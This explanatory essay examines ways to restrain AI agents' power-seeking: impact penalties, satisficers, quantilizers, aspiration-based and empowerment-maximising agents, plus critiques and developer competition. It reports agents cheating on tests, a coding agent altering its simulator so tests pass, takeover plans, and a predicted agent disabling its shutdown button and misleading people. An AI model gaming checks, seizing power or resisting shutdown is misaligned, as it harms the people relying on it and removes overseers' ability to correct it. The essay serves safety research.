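In some runs, Azarm and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that they would review its approach for shortcuts. This soft pressure against cheating on the tests didn't make the agents idle. GPT-5 mini's completion rate rose from 20% to 38%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little. Some of GPT-5 mini's extra completions may not be real, because it sometimes cheated to pass. Some of the change may also be chance, since there were only 10 runs for each set of instructions. The added sentence didn't reduce power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 2.0% of tasks without it and 2.14% with it.

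Grok 4 Fast, which had no power limit, showed the clearest early stopping. When a task proved difficult, it tried for four or five turns and moved on. It cheated the least of the seven models, but it never completed more than 43% of its tasks. Azarm and colleagues explain that it gave up before reaching the point where other models began to cheat.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed between 75% and 81% of its tasks with a corrected power-seeking rate of about 1%. An owner who looked only at the safety results would choose Grok 4 Fast and might mistakenly think its low output was necessary for good behaviour.

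## Is aiming for "good enough" a better way to restrain an agent?

Designers can also restrain an agent by limiting how hard it searches for the plan with the highest reward. In the workshop example, seizing the factories earns 1.0 and filling the whole order earns 0.9, so an agent has a reason to seize them only if it wants the extra 0.1. An agent that settled for 0.9 could fill the order without anyone having to measure its power.

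### Accepting any plan above a threshold

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, three of the six workshop plans pass: the efficient line, the full order and the takeover. The agent can't stay idle, because idling earns 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the small batch is enough, so the agent may leave half the order undone.

The threshold doesn't determine which passing plan the agent chooses, and the takeover passes every threshold that filling the full order does. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out that an agent able to rewrite its own program can pass easily by turning itself into a maximiser, which always takes the plan with the highest expected reward. A maximiser expects at least as much reward as a satisficer in the same position, and rewriting the program may be easier than working out how to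 fill the order.

Readers asked why an agent that already expects to reach its threshold would bother becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that a maximiser would also reach the threshold, so nothing in the design discourages the change. One reader described a case where an agent with a target of 9 paperclips has to become a maximiser to meet it. The agent enters a game show and gets 8 paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can turn down to get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, so it expects 9.

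An agent that chooses its whole strategy before the toss can plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would already behave like a maximiser. Another reader replied that it would still be closer to a satisficer, because when several strategies are good enough, it can choose among them in its usual way.

Other readers wanted to cap the reward itself. An agent that only has to reach 9 expected paperclips can accept a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If paperclips after the ninth add no reward, that gamble is almost worthless. But the agent still maximises its expected reward, which it can always raise slightly by becoming more certain that it has 9 paperclips. Armstrong expected it to count them obsessively. It would also have a reason to take the precautions that a power penalty discourages,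 such as guarding its off switch.

A better remedy is to choose the acceptable plan with the least impact, much as Saisubramanian and colleagues' slack method does. Both guarantee performance but set no limit on harm, so a satisficer can't replace a power limit. It needs an impact measure to choose among acceptable plans, and a cap in case they are all dangerous.

### Choosing at random from the best human plans

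In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent she called a quantilizer, which chooses partly at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives an example of the problem she wanted to solve, in which an agent has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

Designers start with a source of plans they trust, such as records of what human workers have done. The agent ranks these plans by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. At q = 1, it copies the source, and as q approaches 0, it picks the source's highest-scoring plan.

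In his 2019 forum post *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey gave the reason for trusting such a source. People may forget some possible failures when they write the reward, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. A plan that people rarely carry out should also be rare for the agent.

To see how rare, let D(p) be the probability that the source produces plan p, and Q(p) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The best fraction contains a share q of the source's total probability. The agent discards everything else and scales up what remains by 1/q, so for every plan

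Q(p) ≤ D(p) ÷ q

Now let h(p) be the harm that plan p does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(p) and adding over all plans gives

Σ Q(p) h(p) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(p) h(p)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's. If q is 0.01 and the source has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times that, or one in ten thousand. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which plans are disastrous or how to measure power.

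How much work the agent does depends on how often the source produces good plans. Suppose half of the workers' past plans were small batches, 30% were medium batches, 15% used the efficient line, just under 5% filled the whole order, and one in a million was a takeover.

| q | What the agent usually does | Average reward | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the workers | 0.595 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
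| 0.5 | Medium batch or better | 0.69 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.2 | Efficient line or full order | 0.825 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.05 | Full order | 0.9 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.01 | Full order | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | Takeover | 1 | Certain |

Lowering q from 0.05 to 0.01 makes a takeover five times as likely but barely increases the reward. The agent already fills nearly every order once q is down to the fraction of the workers' plans that would fill the order.

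If the source succeeds with probability g, a quantilizer succeeds with probability g/q, or always if q is g or less. Designers who want guaranteed success must therefore set q no higher than g, and the lowest limit they can then put on the chance of disaster is the source's chance of disaster divided by g. If workers fill one order in 1,000 and cause a disaster once in a million, that limit is one in 1,000. If they fill orders as rarely as they cause disasters, there is no useful limit. The agent also can't use a method that the source never produces, so it would never invent a better way to bend wire.

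### Where the quantilizer's guarantee weakens

The limit applies to one draw, but an agent that fills many orders makes many draws. If each draw has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, 10,000 independent draws have about a 63% chance of including at least one disaster. The risk is worse if the agent makes a fresh draw at every step of a job. At q = 0.5, each action can become twice as likely as it was in the source, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become 1,024 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, extends the method to jobs with many steps, gives an algorithm for finding the policy, and concludes that finding it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

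The limit also assumes that all effects missing from the reward are harmful. Suppose half of the workers' plans make many paperclips but do hidden damage worth 10, and the other half make fewer but have hidden benefits worth 10. The hidden effects average zero, so the source looks safe. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from the first half, so it does damage worth 10 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only copying the source exactly gives any guarantee.

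Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, though its real job was to move forward without falling. In another, a pinball agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks and did badly at the real job. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every task.

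The quantilizers did less well against agents that simply copied the human demonstrations. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the copying agent in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's agents learned from a limited number of recorded games (380 for pinball), so they only approximated the quantilizer in the proof. A 2024 revision of LessWrong's *Quantilization* page still described the design as "more of a theoretical tool" than something engineers could build.

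A quantilizer could replace a power penalty for work that people already do well and safely. For other work, the two work better together. They are easy to combine because the proof of the quantilizer's limit on harm holds however the agent ranks plans, so designers can rank them by reward minus a power penalty and keep the same limit. At λ = 0.03, the takeover scores −0.2 and drops to the bottom of the workshop list. Even an agent with q = 0.01 then fills the order and never takes over. If the measure missed nine-tenths of the takeover's impact, the takeover would score 0.88 and return to the top. A penalised maximiser would then choose it every time, but the quantilizer would choose it only once in 10,000 draws.

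### Aiming for a target

A satisficer with a threshold of 100 paperclips will also accept a plan that makes a million. An aspiration-based agent aims for an expected result within a target range, which can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) worked out how such an agent can plan a job with many steps. Co-author Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had the original idea.

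The agent first calculates the lowest and highest results it could expect from each situation and each action. At each step, it then keeps its target at the same relative position between these limits. Suppose the owner wants 100 paperclips and the agent has to order wire, which is equally likely to arrive in a large or a small delivery. It could make up to 250 paperclips from a large delivery and up to 150 from a small one. If it orders wire, it can therefore expect to make anywhere from 0 to 200 on average, and 100 is halfway up that range. When the wire arrives, the agent aims for halfway up its new range, which is 125 after a large delivery and 75 after a small one, so the average is still 100.

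The agent can also reach a target on average by choosing randomly between two actions. Suppose the small delivery has arrived, and the agent's machine has a slow setting that makes 60 paperclips and a fast one that makes 100. The agent prefers the slow setting because it is less likely to cause damage. If it chooses the slow setting 62.5% of the time and the fast one 37.5% of the time, it makes an average of 75 paperclips.

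Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets its target on average whenever the target is achievable and the agent has a correct model of its world. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of situations, none of which can recur. Designers can check whether a target is achievable before the agent starts work, instead of finding out when it does nothing.

An agent can meet a target on average and still leave individual jobs unfinished. In the example, a customer who ordered 100 paperclips may get 60 or 125, although the agent could have made exactly 100 from either delivery. An agent could even meet the target by making 10,000 paperclips one time in 100 and none otherwise. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring plans whose results vary less. Designers can also set targets for the probability of particular events, such as at least a 95% chance of a full order and at most a 1% chance of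 a broken machine.

Even then, the agent may do less well than it could, because it sometimes has to narrow its target range to fit the options available at the next step. An agent told to achieve "at least 95%" can therefore end up with a target range that excludes the highest chance of success it could still reach.

### Using the freedom to be safe

Usually only a few plans achieve the maximum reward, but many can meet a target, so the agent can choose among those by other criteria and still do its task. One criterion that Dima and colleagues propose is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. An agent with one action left and four possible outcomes to choose from has a potential of 2 bits, and one with 1,024 has 10 bits. In the workshop, taking the master key would raise this number. Another criterion is how far the agent departs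 from a default policy, which it might learn by watching people do similar jobs.

The agent treats these criteria as preferences and still chooses partly at random. Dima and colleagues fear that strictly minimising any safety measure would lead back to extreme plans, and they think an adequate action chosen at random is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

The published tests mostly measure computing time. In small, randomly generated worlds, the number of rounds of calculation needed to set up the targets grew roughly in proportion to the number of things the designers wanted to control. Dima and colleagues also mention promising early results from agents that learn by trial and error with a single target. They report no comparison of how much work these agents finish or how much harm they do.

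An aspiration-based agent can use AUP's impact measure as one of its safety criteria. The agent must meet its target first, so this would avoid the main drawback of a soft penalty, which is that a large λ can make the agent idle. However, if the owner sets a target that only a takeover can meet, the agent will take over, so designers would still need a hard cap.

### Making people more powerful

Heitzig and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, propose an agent that tries to increase the power of the people around it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put no limit on the agent's own power. The agent considers many goals a person might have and estimates the probability, V, that she could achieve each one. Her power is

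W = log₂ Σ V²

where the sum runs over all the goals. If she can choose between two outcomes and be certain of getting the one she picks, her power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different outcomes, each of the four goals has a probability of a half. The sum is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, and her power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the agent for making people's choices reliable.

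When the agent adds up the power of several people, it gives extra weight to those who have least. With the settings Heitzig and Potham chose, no gain for someone who already has at least 1 bit of power can make up for taking another person's last bit. The agent maximises the total "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one, in case the measure misses something important.

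This agent doesn't need to know what anyone wants. In a small simulated world, a person stood behind a locked door that only the agent could open. Heitzig and Potham trained the agent five times without any reward for the person's actual goal, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out how the agent would behave in several simple situations. It would offer people a manageable number of options, because too many would make them choose badly. It would tend to follow social norms and commit in advance to carrying out instructions, which would make it easier for people to plan. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible but would eventually obey, because a person whose instructions had no effect would have less power.

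In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give an example of a person who makes a mistake in 10% of her commands. For a typical setting, the agent asks her to confirm once. If the two answers match, the chance that it has understood her correctly rises from 90% to about 99%. She loses a little time but gets the job done.

Other predicted behaviours are more worrying. The agent might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it can understand. It might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. In the 2026 analysis, it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless it expects people to press either button too often or to lose too much while it is paused. Heitzig and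 Potham are unsure whether to call these behaviours undesirable, since the agent would adopt them only when they increased its measure of human power. They call for others to look independently for faults in the design, and plan a separate paper with larger tests.

An agent that decides for itself whether people may switch it off still needs a separate limit on power. The usual power penalty would discourage it from disabling the button, but could also interfere with its work. When the agent in the test fetched the key, it gained access to new places, which AUP penalises, so if λ were too large, the agent would leave the person behind the locked door. Heitzig and Potham suggest another combination, in which the agent pursues an ordinary task on condition that human power never falls below its starting level. They warn that there may be no plan that satisfies this condition, and designers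 would then have to relax it or leave the task undone.

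## Which tasks does a power limit rule out?

A power limit does the least harm to jobs that need little power. An agent can sort invoices, find a fault in a program or bend 100 paperclips and gain hardly any ability to do other things. Other jobs need power for a while, as when a repair robot needs the keys to a building. Sometimes the result the owner wants is itself a large change, such as the end of a disease or the defeat of a dangerous AI system, and the limit may prevent it.

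### Borrowing power

AUP discourages an agent from giving back the power it took for a task, though designers might hope it would. In the master key example, taking the key raised the agent's total ability from 16 to 23, an impact of 7/16, or 0.44. Returning the key later would lower its ability to 16, while doing nothing would leave it at 23, so returning the key has an impact of 7/23, or 0.30. The agent avoids that penalty by keeping the key.

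Suppose the owner pays for the order only if the key is back on its hook. Filling the order then has a total impact of 0.74, and the value of λ above which the agent settles for a single batch falls from 0.53 to about 0.29.

If the penalty applied only to gains in power, the agent could return the key without penalty. Designers can also make the power expire. If the key stops working at six o'clock whatever the agent does, the agent isn't penalized for losing it, and the penalty for taking it is smaller because the agent can use it for only a few hours. OpenAI's time-limited scopes apply the same idea to language-model agents.

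### When the job is a large change

Turner concedes that AUP would probably not let an agent secure a good future for the world by itself. The agent would need enough power to stop other AI systems before they became dangerous, and AUP penalizes gaining that power whether the agent's goals are good or bad. Turner still expects a limited agent to do useful work, guided by its task reward and its owners' ability to switch it off, but he says people can't ask it to solve all their problems.

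In 2018 Turner was more hopeful. He argued that if a goal requires a high-impact plan, designers can relax the limit gradually, and the first plan that reaches the goal will have no more impact than the goal requires. This works only if every catastrophe has much more impact than the job. Suppose stopping a rival's AI has an impact of 38 and the least disruptive catastrophe has an impact of 40. With a reward gap of 0.3, Turner's simple buffer criterion gives 40/38 × 0.3, or about 0.32, but the result must be at least 1 to guarantee anything.

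A large change also has many consequences that nobody listed in the task. For example, a cure for a common disease would empty hospital wards and increase the number of pensioners. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, the original forum thread where Turner collected objections, one commenter pointed out that an agent that minimises side effects will minimise good ones too. The commenter also thought it hard to specify the difference between a side effect and an effect that follows from doing the job.

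### Letting one large effect through

Designers can't list every harm they want to prevent, but they usually know which benefit they want. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) therefore proposed restricting an agent's effects in general while exempting the chosen benefit.

They use a soft penalty, but their baseline is a world in which the agent never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. With this baseline, the penalty might deter the agent from any noticeable work, because even news that an AI had done something could affect later AI research or economic policy. There might therefore be no penalty weight at which the agent was both active and low-impact.

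In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if someone supplies the correct x and y coordinates. A single low-impact agent won't supply them, because saving the planet is a large change.

Armstrong and Levinstein divide the job between two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice is scored only on what would happen if Bob were switched off. The laser would then lack the correct y-coordinate and miss, so supplying the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing, and Alice earns its reward with almost no penalty. Bob supplies the y-coordinate for the same reason. In reality, both agents are almost certain to be on, so the laser hits the asteroid. If each had an independent 1% chance of staying off, both would be on about 98% of the time.

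The penalty still discourages Alice from escaping from its computer or hiding something dangerous in its answer, because either would change the world even with Bob switched off. But Alice has no reason to avoid harm that would occur only if both agents were on.

The arrangement fails if the agents can find out about each other. If they are robots that walk to the laser and meet there, for example, Alice must act as though Bob were off while watching him move. Armstrong and Levinstein expect such agents to invent complicated explanations for what they see, and say the agents' behaviour would probably become undefined.

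As a possible remedy, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that each agent could work out general rules of low impact for the case where the other is off, such as "don't take over the world", and then build a helper that follows those rules in every case. However, a rule such as "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if Bob is on" also has a low impact whenever Bob is off. They knew of no easy way to exclude artificial rules like this one.

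The method also requires a job that designers can divide into parts that have no effect on their own. A pair of coordinates is easy to divide this way, but curing a disease is harder because it involves years of trials and many people who would notice what the agents were doing.

### Asking for advice instead

In the 2018 discussion, Turner said that saving humanity from natural disasters was not a job for a low-impact agent. He thought it would be better to use such an agent as a technical adviser that helps people design an agent for the job, though he admitted that making the adviser useful was "not trivial".

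The size of the penalty for giving advice depends on what the penalty measures. Suppose the adviser explains how to build a much faster wire-bending machine, and the owner builds one that the adviser can't control. AUP measures changes in the adviser's own abilities, which may be slight, so the penalty may be small. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares the whole world with one that never had the adviser, so it could be large.

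They suggest leaving the content of the adviser's message out of the comparison. The penalty then prevents the adviser from influencing the world except through the message. They call this an "unsafe output channel" and warn that the message could still be very dangerous.

Another version, for stock market advice, is stricter. The agent recommends one of 1,000 stocks, or if it never switches on, a stock is chosen at random. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owner makes an announcement. The penalty compares only worlds in which she makes that announcement. The agent may therefore help her pick the winning stock, but the resulting world has to resemble one in which she picked it by luck.

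A random choice succeeds one time in 1,000, so success by luck is unusual but not bizarre. The agent makes success more likely without making the world much stranger than a lucky guess would. Armstrong and Levinstein want the chance of success without the agent to be reasonably high, which limits the method to results that people might have achieved anyway. A random message almost never contains a cure for cancer, so a world where the agent finds a cure has no ordinary lucky world to be compared with.

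A commenter on Turner's 2018 design argued that an AUP agent might not warn people about an approaching disaster that they could prevent only if warned. People who survive can still interfere with the agent, so saving them affects how well it can achieve many goals. Turner replied that he expected AUP agents to prevent disasters that wouldn't disable them, and that an agent rewarded for protecting people would gain nothing by causing a disaster. But he agreed that an agent might not warn people about a disaster large enough to end human control over the agent.

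After Turner's 2021 interview on AXRP, a listener asked whether the idea of low impact fails if people use what they learn from a limited AI to build a high-impact one. Turner thought it doesn't, because the limited AI would have left people as able to pursue their goals as before, and building the other system "seems 'on us'". The listener replied that this depends on how the agent models people. Their options look unchanged if the agent treats them as free to do anything with its advice, but the advice may change their future a great deal if the agent predicts what they will actually do. Turner said he was describing a way to think about impact, not how an agent would calculate it.

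Deciding who is to blame doesn't make the advice safe. An owner can test a new way of bending wire on a few paperclips before building the machine. If she asks for the design of a powerful AI system, she may have no comparable way to test it, in which case a limit on the adviser's own power gives her little protection.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, doubted that low impact was the right aim at all. In a passage that Turner quotes in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Christiano says he wants AI to help people negotiate, design and enforce agreements on dangerous technology, improve their institutions and build better-aligned AI. All of that would change the world a great deal, so he asks in what sense the terrible outcomes have a higher objective impact than the intended ones.

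He also expects failure to be gradual. He fears that AI will make the world change faster and become more complicated, and that people will understand less and less of it. They would keep relying on AI because they don't believe others will give them time to slow down. Over months or years, they would lose the ability to choose their future. This might lead to a catastrophe, but the cause would not be an AI that had a large impact when someone asked for a small one.

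A limit on each agent may not prevent this. In the workshop, filling the full order has an impact of 5 and the takeover has an impact of 40, so if impacts added up, eight agents filling ordinary orders would match one takeover. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed the same problem and suggested making each agent indifferent to whether the others exist. They called this a patch for one known fault and wanted a proof that there were no other faults.

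Christiano thought low-impact agents would suit one situation, in which people know how to build an AI that could transform the world, agree not to build it, and worry mainly about building it by accident. He considered this situation unlikely and without precedent, though someone very pessimistic about the alternatives might still see it as the best hope.

### How Turner's view changed

Turner had started the thread to collect objections and said he wouldn't argue against them there. His own list already included the point about gradual failure. He repeated it in the conclusion to his later essays, where he also said he was not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI.

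Turner's main answer was that the research had another purpose. Matthew Barnett's post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists several possible benefits, and the one that most interested Turner was clearer thinking about AI risk. He had learned from attempts to repair AUP how an agent can still have reasons to seek power when designers are trying to remove those reasons. The attempts also led to his mathematical work on when agents seek power. These benefits may justify the research, but they don't answer Christiano's doubts about using the agents.

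Turner later became less enthusiastic about the work on power-seeking too. A commenter on *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, his account of his doctoral years, agreed that impact measures are not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion. But the commenter thought a better understanding of power-seeking was useful, and asked why Turner wished he had stopped working on it sooner. Turner replied that the research was more useful than nothing, but he found it implausible that anyone would credit it with solving the alignment problem.

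Turner has also rejected his essays' assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He now calls this a misconception in a note at the top of one essay. He thinks of reward as a signal that changes an AI system during training, much like a setting for how strongly it learns from each example. On this view, subtracting a power penalty from the reward may train an agent out of certain habits, but the agent won't necessarily weigh every plan against its impact. The formulas for λ describe an agent that does, so they may be a poor guide to how an agent trained with the penalty will behave.

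### Competition between developers

A limit requires extra time and computing power from developers even before it prevents any work. Turner lists the computing power to calculate impact, the time to build the measure, and longer training if designers start with a strict limit and relax it slowly. A competitor that skips all this can release its agent sooner.

A firm may also bear only part of the harm it risks. Suppose a limited agent earns the firm 0.9 per job and an unrestricted one earns 1, but the unrestricted agent has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs H and earns nothing. The limited agent is the better choice when

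0.9 > (1 − p) − pH, so p > 0.1 ÷ (1 + H)

If a disaster costs society 1,000, the limit is worth keeping whenever the risk is above about one in 10,000. But if the firm would pay only 1% of that cost, H is 10 for the firm, and it gains by dropping the limit if the risk is below about one in 110. When the risk is between those two figures, dropping the limit benefits the firm but makes society as a whole worse off.

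Turner thought the situation would be especially bad if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, which is when impact limits would matter most. The first developer to remove its limit or relax it too far "ends the game". If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one does is 40% in the first year and 92% within five years.

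### How much restriction leaves an agent useful

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that developers of very capable agents must restrict them in some way if they fix the reward in advance and judge the agent only by outcomes. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages occur because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens their thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that did nothing would have left the grid as people run it now.

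Their mathematical model assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and finds the plan with the highest stated reward. A capable agent with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world into something of almost no value to people, whereas an agent that knows nothing would do little harm. In the basic version, learning how good one outcome is also gives no information about any other. To get safe results, the designers must then convey at least this many bits of information about what they want:

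(1 ÷ p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

Here v is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and w is roughly the value that a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would produce. The quantity p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, where that outcome is the one with the highest average chance.

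If v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the designers need about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme values. For the coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes because most would be unattainable. They expect the requirement to remain very large even if the agent can tell that similar outcomes are about equally good. The argument for restricting capability therefore depends on these rough estimates as well as on the theorem.

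Their main result on restriction concerns an agent that has to stay close to uninformed behaviour. It chooses a set of probabilities P for its possible plans so as to maximise

β × (expected stated reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is an even mixture of the plans that look best to someone who knows neither the environment nor what the designers truly want. KL is a standard measure of how far P departs from P₀, and a larger β loosens the restriction. (The paper writes β as λ, but raising it has the opposite effect to raising a penalty weight.) Suppose P₀ contains two plans, with stated rewards of 1 and 0. The agent picks the plan with the higher reward half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

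Marklund and colleagues prove that even if designers can convey very little information, some stated reward and some value of β will produce better results on average than P₀. The only other conditions are that there are finitely many plans and outcomes and that some plans in P₀ may turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because the agent must be neither too capable nor too restricted.

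The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find the right β, or show that the reward they already have would work. The improvement could also be tiny, and Marklund and colleagues describe the level the agent has to beat as "useless but benign", like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies on the floor. Their restriction measures distance from uninformed behaviour instead of power, so the result doesn't establish that any setting of a power penalty is both safe and useful.

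Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restricting an agent reduces the value it can produce, but don't calculate by how much. They think the great promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do. For example, designers could reward an agent for curing cancer without telling it how. An agent that must stay close to uninformed behaviour may never find a cure. They regard reducing the risk without this loss as an open problem, and suggest that the agent might keep learning what people want while it works, partly by asking them.

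### When a limited agent is worth using

The value of a limited agent depends on what else its owner could safely use. An agent that fills 80 orders out of 100 is a poor substitute for one that safely fills them all, but it is valuable if her only other choice is to fill 30 by hand. The job must also need much less impact than any catastrophe, or she will have no safe setting that lets the agent do it. If the agent's main product is advice, someone has to be able to check it before acting on it.

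Many ordinary jobs could meet these conditions. In 2021 Turner still thought the approach roughly suited small deployments where an agent's mistakes would not be serious. He gave the example of a robot that might have smashed furniture but instead makes the mistake of driving to a distant part of a warehouse.

For AI systems that could transform the world, every competing developer would have to keep its limits, not just one careful owner. That probably requires laws, customers or an agreement between developers to ensure that a developer loses more by removing a limit than it gains from the extra work. Someone would also have to monitor the combined effect of many limited agents, since together they could change the world in ways nobody chose even if each stayed within its own limit.
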